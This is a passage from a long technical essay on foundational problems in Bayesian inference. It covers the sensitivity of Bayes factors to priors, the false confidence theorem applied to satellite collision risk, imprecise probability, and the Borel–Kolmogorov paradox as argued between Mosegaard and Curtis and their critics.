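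He also notes that 0.0063, the lowest value for any prior of this type, is 21 times the p-value. A prior that put all the alternative's probability on the observed share would give 0.0015, still about five times the p-value. A frequentist will reply that a p-value was never meant to be the probability that chance is the explanation. Berger is familiar with this reply and mentions a survey in which half of 24 cardiologists misunderstood what a p-value of 0.05 meant; the doctors who wrote the survey also got the meaning slightly wrong.

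Much of the conflict disappears if we test a small interval instead of an exact value. Hardly anyone cares whether the share is exactly one half, and a slight fault in the machine could move it by 0.0002. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) mentions this replacement, which lets one prior cover both hypotheses. If "no effect" means a share between 0.499 and 0.501, a Bayesian with a uniform prior is practically certain of it, and the frequentist's 95% confidence interval, from 0.50008 to 0.50027, lies within that range. But some sciences need exact hypotheses. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) argues that they are often a good approximation in particle physics, where a particle may not exist.

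### The cost of a vague prior

Gelman and Yao complain that a prior's width can change a Bayes factor while barely affecting the estimate. This objection goes back to Maurice Bartlett in 1957. Suppose a measurement is 3 standard errors from zero. If the prior for the effect is uniform from −K to K standard errors, the Bayes factor in favour of zero is about 0.0089 × K. When K is 10, the Bayes factor is 0.09, so the data favour an effect by 11 to 1. When K is 1,000, it is 8.9, so the data favour zero. As K grows without limit, the probability that the effect is zero approaches 1 whatever the data are.

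An improper prior doesn't help. We can write a flat prior as any constant c, since its mass is infinite. The constant cancels when we estimate a parameter, but not when we test whether the parameter is exactly zero, because that hypothesis has no such constant. The analyst can therefore get any Bayes factor by choosing c. Lindqvist and Taraldsen show how misleading this can be. If zero has a prior probability of 1/2 and we set the density everywhere else to 1/2, the posterior probability of zero can never exceed 0.285. Yet if we replace the flat part with wider and wider proper priors, the posterior probability of zero approaches 1.

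Someone who knows nothing about an effect might sensibly choose a very wide prior to estimate its size. In a test of whether the effect exists, the same prior expresses a strong opinion that any effect must be huge, so a modest result counts as evidence against an effect. Bayesians who test hypotheses therefore need a prior with a definite scale, which requires some knowledge of the subject.

### Asking an expert

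For a subjective Bayesian, a prior should come from that knowledge. *Prior elicitation* means turning what an expert knows into a distribution. *elicito* (2025), which presents software for this, describes a process in which the analyst chooses the experts and the questions, interviews the experts by a structured method, and then fits a distribution to their answers.

Experts tend to be too sure of themselves. Berger reports a rule of thumb among Bayesians that people who state the variance of their own error understate it by a factor of at least 3. If so, an expert's 95% interval would contain the truth only about 74% of the time. He cites some evidence from a project to measure the distance to Cepheid variable stars, which used observations whose error variances astronomers had worked out with great care. When the researchers estimated those variances from the data, the estimates were about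 twice the stated values in one study and four times in another. The stated variances describe measurement error and are not priors, but the astronomers had based them on their judgment about many unknown quantities.

People can be too confident in their estimates of a prior. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes an experiment in which volunteers estimated a prior probability in a task designed to leave them unsure. Their average confidence was 37 percentage points higher than the share of their estimates that fell within three points of the true value.

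An expert's prior can also contain opinions that the expert doesn't hold. Berger's example is the usual prior for how several measurements vary together. Bayesians often choose it because it simplifies the calculations, but it assigns almost no probability to equal variation in every direction, which is often one of the possibilities the analyst most wants to consider. Statisticians discovered this only while looking for a reference prior for the same problem.

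### Trying more than one prior

If no single prior is beyond dispute, we can try several and see how much the conclusion changes. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) does this for tests with a normal prior centred on zero. For a result 3 standard errors from zero, the evidence for an effect is strongest, at 18 to 1, when the prior's standard deviation is 2.8 standard errors. The evidence weakens as the prior widens further, and beyond about 90 standard errors the data favour zero. Readers can then judge whether anyone would seriously defend a prior that wide. For the psychokinesis data, reporting the whole table of priors is more honest than choosing 0.92 or 0.0063.

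Berger recommends a more formal version, in which the analyst considers every prior compatible with what people believe. Suppose a reactor works only if all of its 100 components work, and engineers know only that each component's reliability is between 0.999 and 1. The reactor's reliability could then be anywhere from 0.905 to 1. If we instead give each component an independent uniform prior, the reactor's reliability lies between 0.944 and 0.958 with 99% probability. Berger says he gets the same interval when he considers all symmetric priors that peak in the middle of each range, and he takes this as strong support for the uniform priors.

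But the interval is narrow mainly because the 100 errors are independent and largely cancel, as they did with the million cells. If the engineers have misjudged a type of steel that all the components contain, the errors won't cancel, and 0.91 is a real possibility. Regulators who insist on the worst case may have such shared errors in mind.

A set of priors can also express ignorance in a way that no single prior can. Suppose we allow every beta prior for the tea-tasting student that counts as much as two cups of data. Before the first cup, the probability of a right answer could be anything between 0 and 1. After 9 right out of 12, it lies between 9/14 and 11/14 (about 0.64 and 0.79). *Inferential Models* (2026) goes further and denies that ignorance has to be expressed as additive probabilities.

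Giving the priors a weight of two cups is still a choice, though. If we allow beta priors of any weight, the set includes some that evidence barely moves, much like the Bayesian who always answers 0.5, and the range still runs from 0 to 1 after a million cups.

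## Can a high posterior probability be trusted? The false confidence theorem

An analyst who uses a set of priors wide enough to express complete ignorance may learn nothing from the data, so most analysts settle on a single default prior and report the posterior probabilities it gives. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) proved the *false confidence theorem*, which shows that some of these probabilities will regularly mislead. It applies when the posterior has a bounded density, as most posteriors for continuous quantities do. Whatever the true value of the parameter, there is then a false hypothesis that receives a posterior probability of at least 95% in at least 99% of repeated samples, and the same holds for any other pair of percentages below 100%.

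The sleeping pill shows how the proof works. After 100 people have tried it, the flat-prior posterior for its average effect is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 hours. The curve's highest density is about 4 per hour, so a range 45 seconds wide can't have a posterior probability above 5%, wherever the curve is centered. Suppose the true effect is 12 minutes. The claim "the effect is not within 22 seconds of 12 minutes" is then false, but its posterior probability is at least 95% in every experiment. To get the false claim's probability above a higher threshold, we choose a narrower range. If the height of the posterior varies from sample to sample, we choose a range narrow enough to keep that probability above the threshold in 99% of samples.

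The proof needs additivity, because whatever probability the narrow range lacks must go to the values outside it. As Martin and colleagues describe it, the false claim combines many narrower claims, all false but not refuted by the data, and their small probabilities add up to a large one. Changing the prior doesn't help. The theorem also covers methods without a prior, such as Fisher's "fiducial" argument, as long as they produce a probability distribution of this kind.

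### Two satellites

Whether a pill's effect is within 22 seconds of 12 minutes has no practical importance, but satellite operators have to ask a question with the same structure. They use tracking data to estimate how far apart two satellites will be at their closest approach. The standard calculation considers only the plane at right angles to the satellites' relative motion. The true separation θ has two coordinates in this plane. In the simplest case, the estimate y has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The satellites collide if the length of θ is no more than R, the sum of their radii.

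With a flat prior, the posterior for θ is centred on y with the same standard deviation σ. The probability of a collision is highest when the estimate is a direct hit, y = 0, and is then

1 − exp(−R²/(2σ²))

If R is a tenth of σ, the maximum collision probability is 1 − exp(−0.005), or about 0.5%. The analyst will therefore always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites will miss each other, even if they are about to collide. Doubling the tracking error lowers the maximum to 0.12%. Balch and colleagues say that errors more than ten times the size of the satellites are "the rule, not the exception", since tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres.

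Suppose the combined radius is 10 metres and the estimated miss is 50 metres. As the error grows from 16 to 35 metres, the probability of a collision rises from 0.2% to 1.5%, which makes sense. But as the error grows further, the probability falls, to 0.002% at 1,600 metres. Engineers call this fall *probability dilution*.

The fall in collision probability would be reasonable if the satellites' paths were random. If an operator's tumbling satellite were on a collision course, the operator could fire a thruster in a random direction, and a bigger push would make a miss more likely. But worse tracking data don't change the satellites' paths.

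### Are the affected claims trivial?

A commenter on the forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain the bullet would land outside that circle. In *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, Martin (2024) concedes it is in a sense "obvious" that such hypotheses exist, and thinks this is partly why most statisticians haven't taken the theorem very seriously.

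Martin (2025) answers in *Possibilistic inferential models* that small hypotheses can be true and large ones false, so a hypothesis's size shouldn't affect how reliably we judge it. A Bayesian won't accept this, since a larger range contains more of the values that might be true. Martin's examples are more persuasive, because their hypotheses don't look contrived.

In one, he fits a straight line to 25 points whose x values lie between −2 and 2. The true line has an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of 0.1, so it crosses zero at x = −3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The false hypothesis is that the line crosses zero to the right of x = −1. Martin simulated 1,000 data sets and reports that a default Bayesian posterior tended to give this hypothesis a relatively high probability. The slope's standard error is about 0.17, so the data don't show whether the line rises or falls, and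 a falling line with a positive intercept crosses zero at a positive x. If the x values are evenly spread, the false hypothesis gets an average probability of about 0.6. The posterior is clearly biased towards it, but the probability exceeds 95% in only a few per cent of data sets.

*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (Martin, 2016) gives a more extreme example, which concerns the ratio of a population's standard deviation to its mean. The true standard deviation is 1 and the true mean is 0.1, so the ratio is 10. With ten observations per data set and a reference prior designed for this ratio, the posterior probability of the false claim that the ratio is at most 9 was usually close to 1. With a standard deviation of 1, the whole range of ratios above 9 corresponds to means between 0 and about 0.11, which is a narrow range compared with the sample mean's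 standard error of 0.32.

*An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) reports a similar problem with the ratio of two means, 0.1 and 0.01. Even with 100 observations for each mean, the posterior gave a probability of 5% or less to the range from 6 to 14, which contains the true ratio of 10, in more than 80% of data sets. But a Bayesian could defend this result, because the data can't distinguish the second mean from zero. The ratio could therefore be almost anything, and it seems fair to think it probably isn't between 6 and 14.

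These hypotheses all concern non-linear functions of the parameters, such as ratios and distances. Martin proved in his 2024 paper that, for normal data and a flat prior, the posterior tends to favour a false hypothesis if the true value lies just outside it and the values the hypothesis excludes form a rounded region such as a disc. For example, if the true separation of two satellites is exactly one standard error, the posterior probability that it is greater than that is above 0.6 whatever the estimate. Noise tends to make distances look longer, as in Stein's example of the 100 useless pills. Claims that a single average lies above or below some value don't have this problem.

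Martin mainly worries that analysts usually won't know which claims are affected. They are supposed to be able to use a posterior to answer any question about the parameters, and software will calculate the probability of whatever claim they enter.

### Upper and lower degrees of belief

Balch and colleagues think poor data should make us reluctant to believe strongly either that the satellites will collide or that they won't. Probabilities don't allow this, because the probabilities of a collision and of no collision must add up to 1. They recommend methods that give each claim two numbers. The lower number measures how strongly the data support the claim, and the upper number measures how far the data fail to rule it out. The upper number for a claim is 1 minus the lower number for its negation. Such theories are called *imprecise probability*.

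Two numbers can mislead almost as badly as one if they are almost equal, so Martin and his colleague Chuanhai Liu also require *validity*. A false claim may receive a lower number of 0.95 or more in at most 5% of samples, and a corresponding limit must hold at every other level. *Inferential models* that meet this condition can't produce false confidence. An ordinary 95% confidence region gives a crude model of this kind, in which any claim that covers the whole region gets a lower number of 0.95 and every other claim gets 0.

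A finer version uses the possibilities that Martin and colleagues applied to sunrises. The upper number for a claim is then the highest possibility of any θ that would make the claim true. For the satellites, the possibility of a separation θ is exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance between θ and the estimate. If the estimated miss is 50 metres and the combined radius is 10 metres, the nearest separation that counts as a collision is 40 metres from the estimate.

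| Tracking error σ (metres) | Posterior probability of a collision | Upper belief in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 35 | 1.5% | 52% |
| 200 | 0.12% | 98% |
| 1,600 | 0.002% | nearly 100% |

The lower belief in a collision is zero in every row, because the best estimate is a miss. The lower belief in the satellites' safety is 0.96 when the error is 16 metres, but it falls to 0.02 when the error is 200 metres. At that point the analyst has almost no reason to believe either that the satellites will collide or that they are safe.

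Balch and colleagues turn this into a rule for operators. The operator draws an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position, extending four standard deviations in every direction, and moves a satellite if the two ellipsoids overlap, allowing for the satellites' size. If the errors are normally distributed, at most about 0.23% of encounters will end in a collision, even if every pair of satellites was heading for one.

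This guarantee can require many unnecessary manoeuvres. Suppose an operator with a tracking error of 200 metres moves whenever the upper belief in a collision exceeds 5%. The operator then moves whenever the estimated miss distance is less than about 500 metres. If true separations are spread evenly over the plane, 2,500 times as many encounters fall within 500 metres as within the 10 metres that count as a collision, so the operator would make about 2,500 manoeuvres for every collision that would have occurred. Balch and colleagues acknowledge that present tracking may not be good enough to keep both collisions and manoeuvres acceptably rare.

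Upper and lower beliefs are also harder to use. An operator who wants to know the expected cost of doing nothing learns only that it lies between zero and 98% of the cost of a crash. A valid method can also tell us nothing, since one that gives every claim a lower belief of 0 and an upper belief of 1 is valid. Raner (2026), in *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*, reports that in large samples the best valid methods lose no precision under the usual conditions. In small samples there can be many valid methods, some of them almost useless, and Raner proposes comparing them partly by the average size of their confidence regions.

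### If the prior is right, so is the probability

Satellites rarely collide, and another commenter on the forum post sees nothing wrong with assigning a low probability to a collision when we know little about where the satellites are. If true separations are spread evenly and σ is ten times R, about 0.5% of encounters with an estimated separation of zero will end in a collision, so the posterior probability matches the collision rate in that group exactly.

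*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) extends this point to any posterior whose prior is the distribution that the true values come from. The false confidence theorem holds the true value fixed. This is equivalent to drawing it from a distribution with all its probability at one point, so any prior that is spread out is wrong. The theorem therefore shows what can happen when the prior doesn't match the distribution of true values. Since analysts can seldom check whether it matches, Liu and colleagues recommend enlarging Bayesian credible regions until they have the right coverage for every true value.

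In his 2016 paper Martin divides Bayesians into those who would bet on their priors and those who wouldn't. Under the analyst's own prior, the chance of getting data that raise a claim's probability more than twentyfold is at most 5%. Suppose the prior spreads the separation evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres. A collision then has a prior probability of one in a million, and its posterior probability will rarely exceed 1 in 50,000. Martin thinks this limit reassures a Bayesian who believes the prior but is a danger to one who chose it for convenience, because the posterior is unlikely to become large even if a collision is coming.

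That conclusion goes too far, because the 5% bound is for all encounters under the prior, and almost all of those are misses. The prior makes a collision hard to detect only when the tracking is also poor. If the operator could track both satellites to within a metre, the same prior would give a head-on collision a posterior probability close to 1.

Balch and colleagues reply that a Bayesian could control the actual frequency of collisions only with a prior based on how crowded the orbits are, and they doubt that anyone will have such a prior soon. This is a fair objection to treating the flat prior as knowledge. But the true frequency of misses probably doesn't change much over a few hundred metres, so a flat prior may be closer to the truth here than in many other problems. The practitioners Morris, Hejduk and Newman also warn, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, that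 adding up the probabilities from many encounters may not give the number of collisions to expect in the long run.

A low collision probability, even if correct, can result from either good evidence of a miss or poor tracking. For two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres, an estimated miss of 50 metres with a tracking error of 16 metres gives a collision probability of 0.2%, and the data are good evidence of a miss. An estimated direct hit with a tracking error of 155 metres also gives 0.2%, but only because the tracking is so poor. The full posterior distinguishes the two cases, since it is about ten times as wide in the second, but the analyst reports only the collision probability, which is the same in both.

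### When should a satellite move?

A Bayesian would also say that 99.5% isn't a high enough probability of safety. If a crash would cost $500 million and a $50,000 manoeuvre would remove the risk, the manoeuvre is worth making when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. A 0.5% chance of a collision is 50 times that. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, give 1 in 10,000 as the threshold that operators typically use.

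A low threshold helps only if the tracking is accurate enough. Balch and colleagues tested the threshold used by NASA's collision-risk group, which treats a probability above 0.044% as high risk. When the tracking error is ten times the two objects' combined radius, this threshold detects 91% of head-on collisions. At 20 times it detects 65%, and beyond about 34 times it detects none, because the calculated probability can never reach 0.044%.

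But when tracking is that poor, a manoeuvre may hardly help. Suppose the error is 1,000 metres, the combined radius is 10 metres and the estimate is a direct hit. The probability of a collision is 1 in 20,000. Moving the satellite 500 metres lowers it only to about 1 in 23,000, since the operator might be moving it into the other satellite's path. Waiting for more tracking data is better, and Balch and colleagues also recommend this if there is time.

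Hejduk and colleagues, who work for NASA's collision-risk programme, acknowledge that a diluted probability can't be "taken as a warrant" that a satellite is safe. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars probably aren't next to each other, but nobody has looked. They still conclude that operators should treat a diluted probability like any other when deciding whether to move the satellite.

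Their reason is that manoeuvres carry risks, such as stuck thrusters, and interrupt scientific work. They therefore take "the satellites will miss" as the null hypothesis and move a satellite only when there is evidence against it. Under Balch and colleagues' rule, operators move the satellite unless there is evidence that it is safe. Both rules are frequentist tests, but they limit different errors. NASA's choice also reflects a judgment about how much inconvenience safety is worth, which Hejduk and colleagues compare to decisions about car safety rules. In *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, Hejduk and Snow (2024) complain that many proposed alternatives are developed only in theory.

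Balch and colleagues call accepting these poorly measured risks "an ill-advised tolerance to blind risk". They are right that operators need to know when a low probability comes from poor measurement. But operators can keep using probability and report the tracking error alongside it.

### A distribution for one question at a time

Some frequentists think the mistake is to start with a distribution for θ and derive a distribution for the distance from it. *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) works directly with the estimated distance instead. The confidence that the true distance is at most R is defined as the probability of getting an estimate at least as large as the observed one if the true distance were exactly R. Calculating this for every R gives a *confidence distribution*, which looks like a posterior but has the right coverage.

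In their example the satellites are just close enough to collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2. The estimated distance is 5 and σ is 2.5. The Bayesian 90% interval, from 2.01 to 9.57, excludes the true distance, while the confidence interval, from 0 to 8.63, includes it. The confidence in a collision is 22%, compared with a posterior probability of about 5%. In repeated simulations the confidence distribution assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only about 5% of data sets, however large the tracking error. The Bayesian method assigned more than 95% probability to a miss increasingly often as the error grew. In *Space Oddity?*, Elkantassi and Davison (2021) also recommend inference about the distance itself, and say that the usual estimate of the collision probability can be badly biased.

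Confidence distributions are additive, so the false confidence theorem applies to them too. Cunen and colleagues claim only that these distributions are safe for statements about intervals. Each quantity also needs its own confidence distribution, much as reference priors require a different prior for each question.

These confidence values are also hard to accept as degrees of belief. In Cunen and colleagues' example, the confidence that the true distance is exactly zero is 13.5%. If the estimated miss is 50 metres, the combined radius 10 metres and the tracking error 200 metres, their formula gives 97% confidence in a collision, while the flat-prior posterior gives 0.12%. Hardly anyone who saw that estimate would bet 97 to 3 on a collision. The 97% is still a valid error rate, because an estimate as small as 50 metres would be unusual even for satellites on course to collide.

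## Is conditioning on continuous data well defined?

An analyst who estimates the distance between two satellites treats the estimate as an exact number on a continuous scale. Before the measurement, the probability of getting exactly that number was zero. Bayes' theorem divides by the probability of the data, so it seems to require dividing by zero. Textbooks replace the probabilities with densities, as in all the continuous examples so far. The geophysicists Klaus Mosegaard and Andrew Curtis argue that this step is illegitimate and that many of the Bayesian methods physicists use are therefore invalid.

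### A meteorite on a meridian

Their argument starts from an old puzzle. A meteorite lands at a random point on a globe, with equal areas equally likely. We then learn that it landed on a particular meridian, a half circle from pole to pole. What is the probability that it landed within 30° of the equator?

That stretch is 60° of the meridian's 180°, which suggests a probability of 1/3. But half the globe's surface lies within 30° of the equator, and a point's latitude is independent of its longitude, which suggests 1/2. The first answer spreads the probability evenly along the meridian, while the second makes it proportional to the cosine of the latitude.

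The meridian has no area, so we can replace it with a thin region and let the region shrink. A strip of constant width gives 1/3. A wedge between two neighbouring meridians, which is widest at the equator and narrows to a point at each pole, gives 1/2. This dependence on the region's shape is the *Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*.

Shafer and Vovk's *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2003) traces the problem to Joseph Bertrand, who asked in 1889 how probable it is that two random points on a sphere lie within a sixth of a degree of each other. Comparing areas gives about 2 in a million, and comparing lengths along the great circle through both points gives about 900 in a million. Bertrand thought the question was ambiguous. Émile Borel replied in 1909 that the second answer was wrong, because a thin bundle of great circles through the first point is much wider 90° away than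 it is nearby. He added that astronomers measure longitude as an angle, and the same error in the angle covers more ground at the equator than near the poles, so the points consistent with a measurement also form a wedge.

The paradox also arises without a sphere. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) uses two independent quantities, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose these are the errors of two thermometers, in degrees, and we learn that they are equal. If we learn this as a difference of 0, the density of the shared error x is proportional to exp(−x²). If we learn it as a ratio of 1, the density is proportional to |x| × exp(−x²). The probability that the shared error is within half a degree of 0 is 52% in the first case and 22% in the second.

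### Conditioning on a variable

Andrei Kolmogorov, whose axioms of 1933 became the standard basis of probability theory, concluded that it makes no sense to condition on an isolated event of probability zero. We first have to say what else we might have learned. If we were going to learn the longitude, the possible results were all the meridians. Each meridian needs its own distribution, and these distributions must average back to the original one. The cosine distribution meets this requirement. If the probability were spread evenly along every meridian, only a third of all meteorites would land within 30° of the equator, but half do. If we were instead going to learn which of a family of parallel circles the meteorite hit, an even spread along each circle would be correct.

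Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026) argue in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* that ordinary Bayesian inference always conditions on a variable in this way. An observation comes from an instrument that could have given other readings, and the model assigns probabilities to all of them.

The sleeping pill shows why the choice of scale then makes no difference. Suppose the average extra sleep, rounded to the nearest hundredth of an hour, is 0.20 hours. The unrounded average is then between 0.195 and 0.205, an interval with positive probability, so the elementary version of Bayes' theorem applies. As the rounding gets finer, the posterior approaches the one we get from densities. If we record the sleep in minutes, or as a logarithm, the width of the interval changes by the same factor for every possible effect of the pill, so the factor cancels. In the thermometer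 example, however, a small interval around a ratio of 1 allows a larger difference between the errors when the errors are large, so the factor depends on what we want to know and does not cancel.

Kolmogorov's definition does not fully determine the posterior. It allows us to change the posterior for any single reading, such as exactly 42, because that reading has probability zero. Yan and colleagues call such changes trivial because nobody will ever observe exactly 42. This reason is slightly odd, since every other exact reading also has probability zero. But real readings are rounded, and conditioning on a rounded interval with positive probability gives a unique posterior.

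### What Mosegaard and Curtis claim

Mosegaard and Curtis (2024), in *Inconsistency and Acausality in Bayesian Inference for Physical Problems*, go much further than the old puzzle. They say that Bayes' theorem itself is "inadmissible in non-discrete spaces". Their main targets are three kinds of method:

- hierarchical methods, which give unknown features of the prior or the noise a prior of their own, as the common rate did for the million cells;
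- empirical Bayes methods, which instead set those features to whatever values make the data most probable;
- variable-dimension methods, which use the data to choose how many parameters a model should have.

All three rely on the *evidence*, the likelihood averaged over the prior. Mosegaard and Curtis argue that the evidence changes when we record the same data on a different scale.

Their simplest example concerns sound waves that cross two blocks of rock. Suppose the data leave all pairs of speeds between 1 and 2 km per second equally probable, and we then condition on the two speeds being equal. If we work with speeds, the common speed is uniformly distributed, so it has a 50% chance of exceeding 1.5 km per second. If we work with slownesses (1 divided by speed), the probability density of the common speed is proportional to its square, and the chance is 66%.

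Yan and colleagues replied that this is conditioning on an isolated event of probability zero, which Bayesian theory doesn't permit. Someone who thinks the speeds are equal should start with a one-speed model and give that speed a prior. Someone who isn't sure can compare this model with the two-speed model. Mosegaard and Curtis answered that they had meant the example to be absurd, and that practitioners often use the method. If so, the example is a fair criticism of those practitioners, but it doesn't show a contradiction in Bayes' rule.

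### Recording the same data on three scales

Their example of empirical Bayes is more serious because it uses only observed data. It has two unknowns, m₁ and m₂, and three readings: 1.5 measures m₂, 1.1 measures m₁, and 0.9 measures half of m₁. Each reading's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −σ and σ, and we want to estimate σ.

A pair of values for m₁ and m₂ has a likelihood of 1/(2σ)³ if it predicts all three readings to within σ, and zero otherwise. With a flat prior, the evidence is therefore proportional to the area covered by the pairs that fit, divided by 8σ³. For σ between 0.233 and 0.7, m₁ can vary over a range of 3σ − 0.7 and m₂ over a range of 2σ, which gives

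(3σ − 0.7) × 2σ / (8σ³) = (3σ − 0.7) / (4σ²)

This is highest at σ = 0.467. Mosegaard and Curtis then replace the first reading with its tangent and get an estimate of 1.029 for σ. Later they replace it with its square and get 1.5, although the data are the same.

We can check this by transforming the reading. If y = tan(d), a small interval of width w around d becomes an interval of width w/cos²(d) around y, so the density of y is the density of d multiplied by cos²(d). The reading d is 1.5, so the factor is cos²(1.5), or 0.0050. The tangent repeats every π, so we also have to know which cycle the reading came from. For the square, the factor is 1/(2d), or 1/3. Neither factor depends on m₁, m₂ or σ, so the likelihood changes only by a constant factor and the best estimate of σ stays at 0.467.

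Mosegaard and Curtis get different answers because they put the predicted value m₂ into these factors instead of the observed 1.5, as Yan and colleagues point out.

| Scale for the first reading | Factor at the predicted value | Resulting σ | Factor at the observed value | Resulting σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.467 | 1 | 0.467 |
| Tangent | cos²(m₂) | 1.029 | 0.0050 | 0.467 |
| Square | 1/(2m₂) | 1.5 | 1/3 | 0.467 |

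Mosegaard and Curtis reply in *Response to: "A note on conditional densities"* (2026) that Yan and colleagues forgot to transform the prediction as well as the data, and they derive the factor cos²(m₂) again by what they call the standard method. But transforming the prediction from m₂ to tan(m₂) doesn't change which values of m₂ fit the reading, and it doesn't make the factor depend on the prediction instead of the reading. Their derivation starts from a distribution of possible true values around the observed reading, whereas a likelihood needs a distribution of possible readings around each true value. The two distributions have the same formula on the original scale, because the errors are symmetrical, but not on the tangent scale.

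The expression cos²(m₂) can't be right, because the probabilities of all possible readings must add up to 1 for any true value. If m₂ is 1 and σ is 0.467, the formula gives a total of about 2.8.

For the square, their formula passes this test, but it describes a different instrument. Its errors are evenly distributed on the squared scale, not on the scale of the reading itself as in the original problem. A physicist may have good reasons to choose either, and the two should give different estimates.

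Mosegaard and Curtis add that the change of scale could reverse a practical decision. They report that the probability of m₂ exceeding 1.6 is zero on the original scale and 10.7% on the tangent scale. But m₂ can be as high as 1.5 + 0.467 = 1.967 on the original scale, not 1.567 as they write, so the probability there is 39%. Even with their likelihood and σ, the probability on the tangent scale would be 41%, so the large difference they report comes from an arithmetic error.

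The same correction applies to their example of a variable-dimension method, which compares a model with one parameter to a model with two. They report a Bayes factor of 2.13 in favour of two parameters when they record the data in ordinary coordinates, and 0.69 in spherical coordinates. The conversion factor again depends only on the data, so it is the same for both models and cancels. (The 2.13 is also a miscalculation. The equations they start from give a Bayes factor of about 1.)

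So changing the scale of the data doesn't change posteriors, Bayes factors or empirical Bayes estimates. Mosegaard and Curtis are right, more narrowly, that the peak of a posterior moves when we change the scale of a parameter. In their example of a gas, with the numbers they suggest, the most probable temperature is 1.00 in one set of coordinates and 1.65 in another, although the probability of any range of temperatures is the same in both. Yan and colleagues at first included this example among the errors, but withdrew that criticism in October 2026. They regard the example as a reason not to use the peak as an estimate.

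Mosegaard and Curtis also worry that hierarchical methods can hide a bad model, a concern that doesn't depend on the paradox. In the example with three readings, the second reading gives an estimate of 1.1 for m₁ and the third gives 1.8. The estimate of σ is large because these estimates differ. The instrument may be noisy, or the assumption that the third reading measures half of m₁ may be wrong, but the method attributes the whole difference to noise. Gelman and Shalizi's checks are meant for problems like this.

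### Mathematical and physical consistency

In their reply, Mosegaard and Curtis accept that Kolmogorov's theory is mathematically consistent, but say that this "does not induce physical consistency". They imagine astronomers who discover that every meteorite in a certain family will hit the same great circle of a planet. The circle is a physical object, and we could measure the number of impacts per kilometre along it with a yardstick. They say this number must be the same everywhere on the circle, whatever family of circles a mathematician prefers.

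They are right that there is only one true density of impacts, but it need not be constant. It depends on why these meteorites hit the circle, or on how the astronomers picked them out. The density is constant if the family consists of all the meteorites that land within a kilometre of the circle, but highest near the equator if it consists of those that land within a hundredth of a degree of a given longitude. Yan and colleagues replied similarly in October that the process of observation determines what we condition on. Borel had already made much the same point in his remark about measuring longitude.

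An experiment by Trésor and Lukashchuk shows that the difference can matter. They simulated an object, such as a robot, with a random orientation. One sensor gave a noisy reading of the whole orientation. A second instrument measured the compass direction almost exactly, and the task was to estimate how far the object tilted up or down. In one version the second instrument worked like a camera, whose errors are angles in space. In the other it worked like a dial on a vertical axis, whose errors are differences in the compass reading.

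Two analysts had the same prior, the same data and the same likelihood for the first sensor, but one assumed a camera and the other a dial. In 2,000 trials at each noise level, the 90% intervals were calibrated only for the analyst who assumed the right instrument. The two analyses agreed when the first sensor was very accurate and differed more as it got noisier. Neither answer was correct in general, so a rule that always spread probability evenly along the great circle would have failed in one of the two versions.

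### When a law holds exactly

A physical law normally enters a Bayesian analysis through the likelihood. For each value of the unknowns, the law predicts the readings, and noise scatters the actual readings around the prediction. Mosegaard and Curtis instead start with separate distributions for the data and the unknowns, then condition on the law that connects them. The combinations of values that satisfy the law form a curve or surface with probability zero, so this setup brings the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox into problems that didn't have it.

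Sometimes, though, a law connects the unknowns themselves, as when two blocks of rock have the same wave speed. If the law is only approximate, the analyst can specify how much the speeds may differ. If they differ by at most 0.01 km per second, the chance that they exceed 1.5 km per second is about 50%. If they differ by at most 1%, the chance is about 58%, because a 1% margin is wider at high speeds. Both conditions have a positive probability, so there is no paradox, but "the speeds are equal" could mean either one.

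Trésor and Lukashchuk ask the analyst to choose a measure of distance along with the prior, and prove that there is then at most one answer. Bungert and Wacker's *The lion in the attic* (2020) also uses geometry to single out an answer. For the thermometers, it gives the answer based on the difference, unless someone measured the ratio. Yan and colleagues object that probabilities shouldn't depend on placing events in a geometrical space. That seems right for data, because the instrument already determines which answer to use, but no instrument does this for a constraint on unknowns.

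The choice of distance can sometimes be tested. Rocks record the direction of the Earth's ancient magnetic field, but when a rock carries two overlapping magnetizations, geologists know only that the direction lies on a certain great circle. Trésor and Lukashchuk compared several distances at 11 sites by how well they predicted measurements left out of the analysis. Distances that accounted for the sphere's curvature predicted better than distances on a flat map at seven sites, but the average improvement was small.

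In the conference abstract *Reverend Bayes, we have a problem*, Curtis, Mosegaard and Zhao (2026) report that changing the parameters can alter conditional priors and shift the results "dramatically" in several kinds of seismic analysis, including some with real data. They also announce a possible solution. If those priors come from restricting a broader prior to a surface, as in the example of the two speeds, we should expect such shifts, and geophysicists have good reason to worry about them.

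If the law is exact, there is no margin of error to specify, and Yan and colleagues advise removing the redundant unknown and choosing a prior for what is left. This avoids any contradiction, but the original prior for two speeds doesn't determine the new prior for one. Two physicists who agreed on the original prior can disagree about the new one, and Bayes' rule can't settle their disagreement before they have data. This is another example of the difficulty of choosing a prior, including one that doesn't change with the parametrisation.
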